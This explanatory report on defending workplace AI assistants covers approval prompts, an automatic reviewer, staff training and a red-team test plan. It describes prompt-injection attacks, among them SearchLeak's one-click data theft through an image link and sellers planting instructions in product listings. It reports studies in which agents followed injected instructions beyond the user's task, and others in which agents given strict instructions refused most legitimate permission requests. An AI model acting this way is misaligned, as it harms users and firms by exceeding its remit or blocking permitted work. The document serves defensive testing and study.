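An assistant may encounter a permission request in the middle of a task and answer it itself. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how well four models do this. In 1,072 trials, each model's task on an Android phone was interrupted by a permission pop-up. Some requests were necessary, such as a clock app's request to send notifications so that an alarm could sound. Others were unnecessary, such as the clock app's request to use the microphone so that the user could stop alarms by voice.

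| Model | Unnecessary requests granted | Necessary requests granted | Unnecessary, with strict instructions | Necessary, with strict instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 56.1% | 95.5% | 1.5% | 52.9% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 26.8% | 74.2% | 0.5% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.6% | 67.6% | 0.0% | 16.2% |

Under strict instructions to deny anything the task didn't need, the models granted almost no unnecessary requests, but they also refused most of the necessary ones. Their decisions also depended heavily on which app appeared to be making the request. During a calendar task, the models granted a request from the calendar in 26 of 32 trials, but never granted the same request when it came from a music app. These errors were ordinary misjudgements, since no attacker was involved.

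A separate reviewer has an advantage over the model doing the task because its designer can keep untrusted text away from the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that sees the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, but not what the tools returned or how Claude justified its actions. Text injected into a web page therefore can't reach the reviewer directly. A quick check either approves each action or sends it for a slower check. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands control back to a person.

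In the study with 1,053 testers, automatic review blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. Testers refused six of the commands it missed, so adding an inattentive person to the automatic review would have raised the total only slightly, to 943.

The reviewer did less well on real mistakes, missing 17% of 52 cases in which Claude had done more than an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. In an office, it might treat "tidy up this folder" as permission to delete the contents. It also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which would be about 48 a day if the firm's 12,000 daily actions resembled Anthropic's programming work.

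Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to try 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with automatic review on. This is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without such safeguards. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, since Codex's own automatic reviewer cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, though OpenAI has since released a newer version.

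An automatic reviewer therefore looks better than a tired person clicking through hundreds of prompts, at least for programming. Nobody has tested whether it also beats a careful person who sees five prompts a day, each showing the recipient, data and source. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The firm could let an automatic reviewer handle routine actions and keep its 240 prompts for people.

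### When an injection persuades the person

An attacker may not need to hide anything from the person who approves an action. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers who plant instructions in their own product descriptions. The seller can't see the user's data, but an assistant that follows the instructions recommends the seller's product and uses what it knows about the user to explain why the product suits them. The facts in the recommendation may all be true.

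Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the assistant and six models as simulated users, in three simulated environments. They compared neutral product descriptions with injected ones over 144 decisions for each combination of user and environment. The injected version raised approvals in all 18 combinations:

| Environment | Approved, neutral description | Approved, injected description | Increase in percentage points |
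|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

In a follow-up test, the simulated users rejected every proposal whose configuration didn't match what they needed, however long the explanation.

These rates can't show how many real people would agree. A simulated user has no money to lose, no past experience with the seller and no other work to do. It may also find another model's arguments more or less persuasive than a person would. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the rates as evidence about their test, not as estimates of real behaviour. But the change in the assistant's own recommendations doesn't depend on how realistic the simulated users are. In PARE, the assistant recommended the seller's product in 42.9% of cases with a neutral description and 99.8% with an injected one.

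A prompt that correctly showed the supplier, the price and the data would not reveal this kind of influence. An automatic reviewer would probably miss it too, because the user did ask for help buying the product. The prompt could at least show that the recommendation drew on the seller's own description. For large purchases, the firm should also have someone compare the options without using the assistant's summary.

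## Training staff

Staff affect an assistant's security in other ways besides approving or refusing its actions. In the invented firm, any of the 600 employees can upload a file, open a link or share a folder too widely. A few administrators choose scopes and exclusions, and developers write the policy engine's rules. If they all took the same course, much of it would cover settings that most of them can't change.

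### A short course for each group

| | Employees | Administrators | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What they decide** | What to upload, which links to open, which connectors to add, how widely to share files | Scopes, exclusions and who may use the assistant | Policies, and which text each model may read |
| **What to teach** | The assistant can use any file they can open, and text from outsiders may carry instructions | Hiding a file leaves its permissions unchanged, and a label may need a separate rule behind it | Refuse anything the rules don't mention, and never let the model supply the values that the rules depend on |
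| **Exercise** | Close one of their own sharing links that works for all staff | Revoke a test connector and time how long it keeps working | Write the rules for a ticket summary, then try to read a different ticket |
| **Length** | 30 minutes | Half a day | Half a day |

The least obvious lesson for employees is that the assistant may treat text they paste into the chat as their own request. They should therefore open outside documents in a new chat that contains nothing confidential, and check any summary against the original before paying or promising anything based on it.

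Administrators need practice in refusing requests for wider access. When a colleague's task fails, granting wider access is the quickest fix, and the colleague will usually be grateful. The course could give administrators three such requests and have them find the narrowest permission that would work for each. Developers should also learn to log what the model read before each tool call.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre similarly advises organisations to train users to distrust an assistant's output, especially when it suggests sharing data or sending messages. It also recommends teaching staff to recognise phrases common in injection attempts, but this seems less useful because employees rarely see the injected text. Its advice to restrict who can switch on connectors is stronger because it doesn't depend on staff remembering their training.

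### What trials of phishing training found

No published trial appears to have tested whether training staff makes injection attacks on an AI assistant less likely to succeed. The centre's advice cites none, and the studies of approval prompts did not compare trained people with untrained ones.

The nearest evidence comes from phishing, in which an attacker tries to trick a person, rather than a model, by email. Many organisations send their staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks on the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this training at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California.

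Over eight months in 2023, the centre sent ten different simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees, each of whom received about one a month. The researchers randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups for the whole study. In four groups, people who clicked saw a training page, which was either static or interactive, and either general or about the email they had just fallen for. In the fifth, the control group, they saw an ordinary error page that didn't mention phishing.

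Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. Even if that means two percentage points, the invented firm would see 12 fewer clicks each time it sent a phishing email to all 600 staff. The choice of email made far more difference. HR Dive, a trade news site, reports that 1.8% of employees clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a false notice about holiday policy. At the firm, those rates would mean about 11 and 185 clicks.

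Ho and colleagues also found that employees who had recently completed the mandatory annual security course were no less likely to click than those who had taken it many months before.

They give two reasons for the weak results. First, training pages reach few people, because only about 10% of staff click in a typical exercise. Those who don't click aren't necessarily safe, since more than half of all employees clicked at least once during the study. Second, people who see the page mostly ignore it. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24% of users completed the material. In the invented firm, about 60 people would see the page after each exercise and fewer than 15 would finish it.

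Staff who finished interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email. Ho and colleagues leave open whether the training helped or whether careful people are more likely to finish a course. Staff who completed more static training pages were more likely to fail later.

*Phishing in Organizations* (2021), an earlier trial, found a similar problem. Half of the participants could see a training page after a dangerous click, and 801 of them clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the half who could not. According to Ho and colleagues, a smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), did find small improvements from training, but emails warning staff of the consequences of failing worked just as well, so the benefit may come mainly from the reminder. Interviews with 25 participants also suggested that training can make people overconfident.

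*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) makes the largest recent claim for training. It reports that susceptibility to phishing fell by 52% within six to eight months at an organisation with more than 1,300 employees, where simulated emails and immediate feedback continued throughout the year. But this figure measures change over time, and Ho and colleagues warn that, without an untrained comparison group, such a fall may occur because later emails are less convincing. The study's more usable finding is that new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about 25% of successful phishing attempts. A firm should therefore probably train people in their first week.

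The design of the training page may also matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people, but the paper estimates that clicking and then seeing the training page also raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

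The researchers suspect that a mistake without consequences emboldens some people. Pages that focused on emotions and mental shortcuts, or that clearly asked people to report suspicious mail, largely removed this effect. Pages that marked the warning signs on a copy of the email slightly increased it. The university showed the page to everyone who clicked, so these findings depend on statistical adjustment and are weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide. They still support building a firm's course around reporting, which would cost little.

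### Whether the results apply to assistants

Training probably helps even less against injection than against phishing. A phishing email has to persuade its reader, who has a chance to notice something wrong, whereas an injection only has to influence the model. In zero-click attacks such as EchoLeak and ReLeak, the employee makes no mistake that training could correct.

Vigilance can fail even when an attack requires the victim to act. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, discovered by researchers at the data-security company Varonis. The victim had to click once on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot then searched her mail, calendar and files without her asking. The stolen data left through an image address that Bing fetched, as in ReLeak. Microsoft rated the flaw as critical and has fixed it.

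An employee trained to check where links lead would have found nothing wrong with this one. Taler says that link-filtering tools would not have blocked it either, because they treat Microsoft's domain as safe. He advises users to be wary of Microsoft 365 links that contain long, encoded text. But genuine links to shared documents are often long and unreadable too, and staff who avoided them all would struggle to do their jobs.

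According to HR Dive, the San Diego researchers suggested that organisations focus on technical measures, such as two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct site. Neither would have stopped SearchLeak, which didn't need the victim's password and could read security codes sent to her by email. Closing the image route and giving the assistant access to less data would have made a difference.

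Other parts of the courses may work better than phishing training because they don't ask anyone to spot a deception. An employee who closes a sharing link during the lesson reduces the data the assistant can reach, and the link stays closed even if she forgets the lesson. That is an advantage because training can wear off quickly; Ho and colleagues cite research in which the benefit of a single session disappeared within a month. An administrator who learns to compare a connector's scopes with its tools can do so for every connector, and a colleague can check the result. Nobody has measured these effects, but a firm can count how many links its staff closed and how many scopes its administrators removed.

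People who know what to do don't always do it. *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2026-2027* (Dobrontei, 2026) reports that 20% of people said they knew how to install software updates but didn't. Where the firm can set a safe default, such as sharing links that work only for named people, it shouldn't rely on training instead.

### A way to report odd behaviour

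Taler notes that a SearchLeak victim might have seen Copilot working for a moment and then giving a strange answer. The data would already have been gone by then, but reporting this could have alerted the firm before the attacker tried the same link on someone else.

Staff need one obvious place to send such reports, ideally a button beside the assistant's answer. The course should tell them to report an assistant that:

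- searches mail or files when nobody asked it to
- asks for approval of something outside the task
- shows an unexpected link or image
- gives a summary that doesn't match the document

The employee should stop using that chat but keep it, and write down the time and what she had asked for. She shouldn't ask the assistant what happened, because its account may be wrong and it might act again.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends a response plan that covers containment, replacing access tokens, reviewing access and telling the people affected. In the invented firm, whoever receives the report could suspend the assistant for that user and revoke its tokens. They would then use the logs to find which text the model read and what it did next. If the text came from an email or a ticket, they should look for copies elsewhere, since the attacker may have sent it to several people.

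A reporting system can be useful even if most people ignore it. In the university campaigns that Hydari and colleagues studied, staff reported 5.6% of the simulated phishing emails. If an attacker sent a visibly suspicious email to the firm's 40 support staff and each independently had a 5.6% chance of reporting it, the firm would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one report. The chance would be lower for an injection that staff can't see. People who had reported one email reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else. This may only show that some people are conscientious, but thanking people who report takes little effort.

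### Data that employees share themselves

A different exposure arises when staff share sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge. CybSafe's *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2025-2026* (2025), produced with the US non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance, found that 43% of workers had done this. This widely quoted figure comes from a May 2025 survey of 2,521 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Australia, India, Brazil and Mexico. It includes anyone who had ever shared such information, whether once or every day.

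The figure was lower in the next edition, the National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Oh Behave! The 2026 Cybersecurity Attitudes And Behaviors Report* (October 2026). It reports that 32% of people who use AI at work had shared sensitive company information without their employer knowing. This may not be a real improvement, because the survey had dropped Germany, Australia and Mexico and added Singapore.

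In these cases the employee sends the data out herself, and no attacker has to be involved. Narrowing the company assistant's permissions won't prevent this if she uses a personal account with another service. If she connects that personal assistant to her work mail, a prompt injection could also reach company data through a tool the firm doesn't know about. Requiring an administrator to approve connectors would prevent that connection.

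Some employees probably share sensitive data because they are confused about what is allowed. In the 2026 survey, 43% of workplace AI users said their employer had not clearly explained what they could share. An approved tool for ordinary work would help, as would a page of examples that employees could read during their 30-minute course.

Such surveys can't show whether training works. In the 2025 edition, 47% of people who had attended cybersecurity training said it had made them better at spotting phishing, which is hard to reconcile with the San Diego results. CybSafe also sells software for managing risks from staff behaviour.

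### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires companies that use AI systems in the European Union to help their staff understand those systems. The requirement has applied since 2 February 2025, and national authorities were due to begin enforcing it on 3 August 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*.

A week before that date, the EU weakened the duty. The original article required organisations to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires them only to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Its preamble explains that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a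 summary from Slovenia's communications regulator.

The duty still applies to organisations of any size in any sector and covers contractors who use AI systems on their behalf. The measures must take account of what people already know and how they will use the system. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* that an organisation doesn't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level, follow a standard course, obtain certificates or appoint an AI officer. However, before the amendment the European Commission warned that just asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough.

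The article doesn't mention prompt injection, so a firm could probably comply with a general course that does nothing to protect its mail. The Bundesnetzagentur suggests role-specific training after the basics, so separate courses for employees, administrators and developers would fit the duty well. The agency also recommends recording what each course covered, how long it lasted and who attended. If an untrained employee's use of AI causes harm, the lack of training may count as a breach of the organisation's duty of care.

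## Testing whether the limits hold

Once the invented firm has narrowed its assistant's permissions, written its rules and closed its outbound routes, it needs to check that these limits work. An attack success rate isn't enough to show this, because it also depends on how well the model itself resists attacks. A model update could change that resistance but shouldn't change the effect of the limits.

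### Submitting one request under four kinds of permission

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) measured compromise and its consequences separately. Running an assistant once with broad permissions and once with narrow ones would be simpler, but the result could mislead because a model's output varies between runs. If the model tried to delete a file in the first run and only read it in the second, the narrow permissions would look effective even though they had blocked nothing.

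In Hagverdiyev's method, called paired replay, the model reads the injected text and chooses its next request once. The software freezes that request and submits it to a simulated service under each kind of permission, restoring the service's data every time. If q is the request, t is the user's task and p is the kind of permission, the experiment records two things:

- C(q, t) = 1 if the task does not permit q, and 0 otherwise. This is compromise.
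- H(q, p, t) = 1 if C(q, t) = 1 and the service carries out q under p, and 0 otherwise. This is harmful execution.

The permission p appears only in the second definition, so changing it can't alter how often the model is compromised.

One published example resembles the salary spreadsheet case. A user asked for a summary of an inventory file, and the returned text contained an injected instruction that directed the assistant to a payroll file. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, requested the payroll file. The service returned it under broad permissions but refused the same request under the other three kinds of permission.

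The broad permission was a valid access token with no limits on actions or files. The second kind of token listed the permitted actions and resources. The third also required the sender to hold a cryptographic key, and the fourth sent each request to a separate policy engine.

The 128 scenarios covered files, calendars, mail and payments. The attacker wanted to destroy or disclose something, cause an outside effect such as sending a message, or gain more authority. Hagverdiyev ran five small models locally, testing each one ten times on every scenario.

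| Model | Valid decisions | Outside the task | Executed, broad permissions | Share of valid decisions | Executed, any scoped permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 | 35.5% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 | 37.8% | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 | 36.7% | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 | 10.4% | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 | 8.9% | 0 |
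| All five | 6,374 | 2,054 | 1,649 | 25.9% | 0 |

The models went outside the task in almost a third of their valid decisions, and the scoped permissions stopped every one of those requests. Hagverdiyev doesn't present this result as a surprise, since a service that correctly refuses everything not on a list will refuse these requests too. The experiment is useful because it shows that the models were just as compromised as before and that the service prevented the harm.

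The other 405 requests failed even under broad permissions. One, for example, was for a calendar that didn't exist. The scoped permissions therefore prevented 1,649 harmful executions, and counting all 2,054 would overstate their effect by about a quarter.

The key and the separate policy engine brought no further reduction, because the scoped token had already cut the figure to zero. They may still be worth having. The key protects against a stolen token, which none of the 128 scenarios involved, and it passed all eight of Hagverdiyev's separate checks of this protection.

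The scoped permissions blocked none of the 2,463 permitted requests. After each blocked request, the model got one more chance to act. With the scoped token, 1,766 of 2,054 second attempts (86%) were safe, and the rate ranged from 54% for Mistral to 100% for Qwen. No second attempt caused harm. However, doing nothing counted as safe, and the experiment did not check whether the user ever got a correct summary.

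Each request's outcome under broad permissions (X) was paired with its outcome under scoped ones (Y), so the difference must come from the permissions, since everything else was the same. Pairing didn't make the comparison more precise. Y was always 0, so Var(X − Y) = Var(X) whether or not the two outcomes came from the same request.

### A small trial in AgentDojo, and what neither test covered

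Hagverdiyev also ran Llama 3.2 3B on six AgentDojo tasks, three in banking and three calendar lookups. With injected text, AgentDojo recorded a successful attack in 11 of 24 runs under broad permissions and in none of 24 under scoped ones. The model completed the user's task in five of those runs under broad permissions and six under scoped ones.

This is weak support for the main result. The model often produced malformed requests, and the injected text reached it in only 15 of the broad runs and 17 of the scoped ones. The assistant also finished just a quarter of its work, which makes it a poor stand-in for one that a firm would use.

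A trial with newer hosted models was even less informative. GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3 made no out-of-scope requests in 253 and 234 valid decisions respectively, so there was nothing for the permissions to block. That is encouraging about the models, at least against simple injections, but it doesn't show whether the permissions worked. A firm with a resistant model could run the same kind of test and see no harm even if its policy engine was switched off.

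The main experiment has three other limitations that matter to a firm. First, Hagverdiyev wrote the permitted actions for each task by hand. In an office, a person or a program has to work them out from a request in ordinary language, which is the difficult part for systems such as Progent and PAuth. A list that was too broad would have let some of the 1,649 requests through.

The experiment also counted only requests outside the task, so a model that wrote a false summary or paid the right supplier the wrong amount could be judged safe. In an earlier pilot, the assistant paid a legitimate bill twice, and its permission to pay the bill did not limit the number of payments. Preventing duplicate payments requires a record of earlier ones.

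The third limitation is that nobody checked the finished work. The scoped permissions didn't block anything the tasks allowed, which is a good sign, but the user may still have received a wrong answer or no answer.

### What zero failures can establish

A rate of zero in a test doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose that each independent scenario has a probability p of producing a harmful execution. The chance of seeing none in n scenarios is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

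(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the "rule of three", because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who report no complications after more than 30 operations. For 128 scenarios, the upper limit is 3/128, or about 2.3%.

Dividing by the 6,374 decisions to claim a limit of 0.05% would be wrong, because those decisions repeat the same 128 scenarios and a fixed permission check gives the same answer to the same request every time. Repetition shows how often a model follows injected instructions, but reveals little about requests that nobody tried. The effective number of tests may be even lower than 128, since scenarios that share an author and a template aren't fully independent, and any scenario in which every model behaved well never tested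 the permissions.

The 2.3% also applies only to attacks like those in the test. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging medical evidence, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied. Hagverdiyev's software looked for forbidden requests to a service, so it could not have counted a leak like EchoLeak's, where the data left through an image in the assistant's answer.

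### How models use access that nothing limits

Stronger attacks can produce much higher rates of compromise. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a test environment called GrantBox around ten existing MCP connectors with 122 tools. Unlike AgentDojo's simulated tools, these connectors reach real services, including cloud infrastructure, databases and email, and use the privileges those services normally require.

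Zhang and colleagues had a language model write 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones. It gave each malicious request a plausible reason to make it fit the surrounding work. They tested every model on 500 combinations of ordinary and malicious requests in each of two modes. The model either chose each step after seeing the result of the last or wrote a complete plan before starting.

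| Model | Attack success, step by step | Attack success, plan first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

Planning first helped three of the four models, probably because the plan reminded them what the user had asked for. It gave much less protection than CaMeL's plan does, because nothing forced the models to follow their plans. The models were somewhat more cautious about attacks that would destroy data or disrupt infrastructure, and sometimes asked for confirmation, but most of those attacks still succeeded.

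These figures measure compromise in a system without firm outside limits. Zhang and colleagues wanted to test the models' own judgement, so they deliberately left out existing defences. No policy engine checked the calls, and privileges weren't limited to what each task needed, so a compromised model could do the damage. The 90.55% figure shows how badly these models handled access they didn't need, but it doesn't estimate the chance that an attack would get past a firm's own restrictions.

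It isn't a general rate of compromise either, because the 500 cases reuse the same 50 malicious requests and newer models have replaced all four of those tested. Anthropic's latest models did far better against the attacks in tests it commissioned, so a firm has good reason to test its own assistant. But a fixed set of attacks can give false comfort. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) bypassed all 12 defences it tested by tailoring attacks to each one, though most had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates.

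The firm can test its permissions against a fairly complete list of forbidden requests. It doesn't have to predict the wording of every prompt injection, which nobody could do.

### Planting marker documents

The firm should test with invented data in dedicated accounts, so that a successful attack does no damage. It can begin by planting marker documents, which look like ordinary files but contain a unique detail, such as the name of an employee who doesn't exist. If that name turns up in an answer, the firm knows which document the assistant read, and if it turns up outside the firm, data has leaked.

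This is an established security method. Open Security Architecture's *SI-20 Tainting* reproduces the control from NIST's catalogue under which organisations embed data that can reveal whether their information has been taken. A simple way to do this is to add false email names.

Each marker should test one limit:

| Marker | Where the firm plants it | Limit it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Invented salary spreadsheet | The payroll site | File permissions |
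| Invented redundancy plan | A site hidden from the assistant | The hiding setting |
| Email with a "Confidential" label | Inbox, Sent Items, Drafts and every other mail folder | The label and its data-loss rule |
| Invented customer's complaint | Ticket 4390 | The rule limiting the assistant to the open ticket |

The firm also needs to set up an outside mailbox and a small web server, used by no real customer, to receive any leaked data. Software can search both for the markers. Any visit to the test server is worth investigating, even if no marker appears, because the assistant may have altered the text before sending it.

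### Permitted and forbidden requests

The first round leaves out the model. A tester uses the assistant's own token to send requests directly to the policy engine, as though the model had proposed them. This tests the limits even if the current model would never make such requests. Muruaga inserted attackers' calls in a similar way.

| Request while ticket 4417 is open | Expected result |
|---|---|
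| Read ticket 4417 | Allowed |
| Save an internal note on ticket 4417 | Allowed |
| Save a note that the customer can read | A person is asked |
| Read ticket 4390 | Refused |
| Open the invented salary spreadsheet | Refused |
| Use a token after it has expired | Refused |

The permitted requests test whether the policy engine refuses too much. The tester should then repeat the forbidden requests without the policy engine, by sending them directly to the connected services. The salary spreadsheet should still be out of reach, because the assistant has no token for the file store. But the ticket system will return ticket 4390, because the assistant's token covers the queue that contains it. Only the policy engine protects other customers' tickets, so no other program should be able to use that token.

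The second round tests the whole assistant. Testers plant a harmless instruction that directs the assistant to one of the markers, then ask for ordinary ticket summaries. They should plant it everywhere outsiders can write, which for this firm would be the body of a ticket, an attachment and the customer's name. A firm whose assistant reads more widely would add emails, calendar invitations and shared files. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a study of coding assistants, similarly places the same injected text in five locations, including source comments and the output of software tests.

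The number of scenarios an organisation needs depends on the failure rate it wants to rule out. By the rule of three, 60 different scenarios without a failure would put the upper limit on that rate at 5%, and 300 would put it at 1%. Running 60 scenarios five times each doesn't count as 300, but the repeats can reveal failures that a single attempt misses. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tried five attacks on an older Claude model. The attacks' average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over 25 attempts.

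If every attack had an independent 57% chance of succeeding on each attempt, almost all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries. They did not, so some attacks evidently kept failing. The firm will therefore learn more from testing a new scenario than from running an old one for the twentieth time, and it should count a scenario as failed if the attack succeeds in any run.

### Counting each outcome separately

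Suppose the firm runs 60 scenarios five times each, with these results:

| Outcome | How the tester recognises it | Runs out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The planted instruction reached the model | 270 |
| Compromise | The model proposed a call outside the user's task | 42 |
| Refusal | The policy engine or a service rejected that call | 38 |
| Other failure | The call failed for an unrelated reason | 1 |
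| Execution | The call went through | 3 |
| Leakage | A marker, or a request carrying one, arrived outside the firm | 2 |
| Finished work | A person checked that the summary was correct and saved | 231 |

The separate counts are more useful than the leakage alone, which would put the attack success rate at 0.7% and might satisfy a manager. In 30 runs the model never read the instruction, perhaps because an attachment failed to open, so those runs don't test its resistance. Almost 16% of the other 270 led to a compromise, so this firm depends heavily on its outside limits.

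The three executions need attention first. If all three came from the same scenario, a single missing rule may explain them. If one of the leaks came from one of those executions and the other came from a run where the model proposed no forbidden call, the second leak must have used a route that the policy engine doesn't check, such as an image in the answer. Adding rules for tool calls would not close that route.

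The firm should also report results separately for each attacker goal. CAISI makes this point with its five attacks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to copying and deleting a user's largest files. One leak of the payroll marker should stop a launch, but ten unwanted calendar entries might not.

The testers should also compare how much work gets finished by running the same 60 tasks without injections, once under the old permissions and once under the new limits. If staff could complete 55 tasks before and only 40 after, they will soon ask for exceptions. A person has to read the summaries, and while reading can also check for harm the assistant could do within its permissions, such as inventing a promise of a refund.

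After fixing what went wrong, the firm should rerun the failed scenarios and write new ones. Passing the old scenarios shows that the repairs worked, but it isn't fair evidence about other attacks, because the firm adjusted its rules to those cases.

### Checking the logs

The test also shows whether the firm could investigate a real attack. The firm can give one person only a user's name and an approximate time, and ask her to reconstruct what the assistant did. If she can't find an attack that colleagues staged the day before, she is unlikely to find a real one from weeks earlier.

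Microsoft records who used Copilot and when, which files or emails it accessed, whether it read or changed them, and whether each attempt succeeded. The record can also include the policy that blocked an attempt and the item's sensitivity label. Another field shows whether Microsoft's software detected an injection in something Copilot read. That field contains no warning when the detector misses an attack, so the firm shouldn't rely on it to find attacks. The firm can use the test to count how many of its planted instructions the detector caught.

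The audit log does not contain the conversation itself. According to TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*, Microsoft sends investigators to other tools, such as its legal-search product Purview eDiscovery, for the full text of prompts and responses. The firm should find out before an incident whether it has a licence for those tools and who may use them. Logs for assistants from other companies may also cost extra, because Microsoft charges for them by volume. It keeps these logs for 180 days, so the firm would lose the evidence of an attack it discovered seven months later.

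Marker documents remain useful after the test. Nobody has a reason to open the spreadsheet of invented salaries, so the firm can set an alert for any access to it. An attacker or just a curious colleague might trigger the alert, but either would show that somebody can open a site that should be closed.

### When to test again

A passing result applies to the assistant as it was on the day of the test. Different changes affect different results, so the firm doesn't have to repeat everything each time:

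| Change | What it could affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or new version of one | How often injections compromise the model, and how much work it finishes | The whole-assistant scenarios |
| New or updated connector | Tools, scopes, sources of untrusted text and outbound routes | Direct requests, then the whole-assistant scenarios |
| New permissions, labels or policy rules | Which requests succeed | Direct requests, including the permitted ones |
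| No known change | Faults on the vendor's side | A short set of direct requests every week |

A firm still needs the first row when it uses a better model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. The number of successful attacks varied sharply between models, but more capable models weren't consistently harder to attack. A firm therefore can't assume that an upgrade will make its assistant more resistant.

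Vendors sometimes change a model or connector without the customer doing anything. Microsoft's log includes the name and version of the model and the version of each plug-in, so an administrator could set an alert for any new value and run the tests that day.

The weekly requests would catch faults that no log field records. A firm that asked Copilot every Monday about a labelled marker in each mail folder would have found Microsoft's label fault of early 2026 within a week, sooner than Microsoft did.
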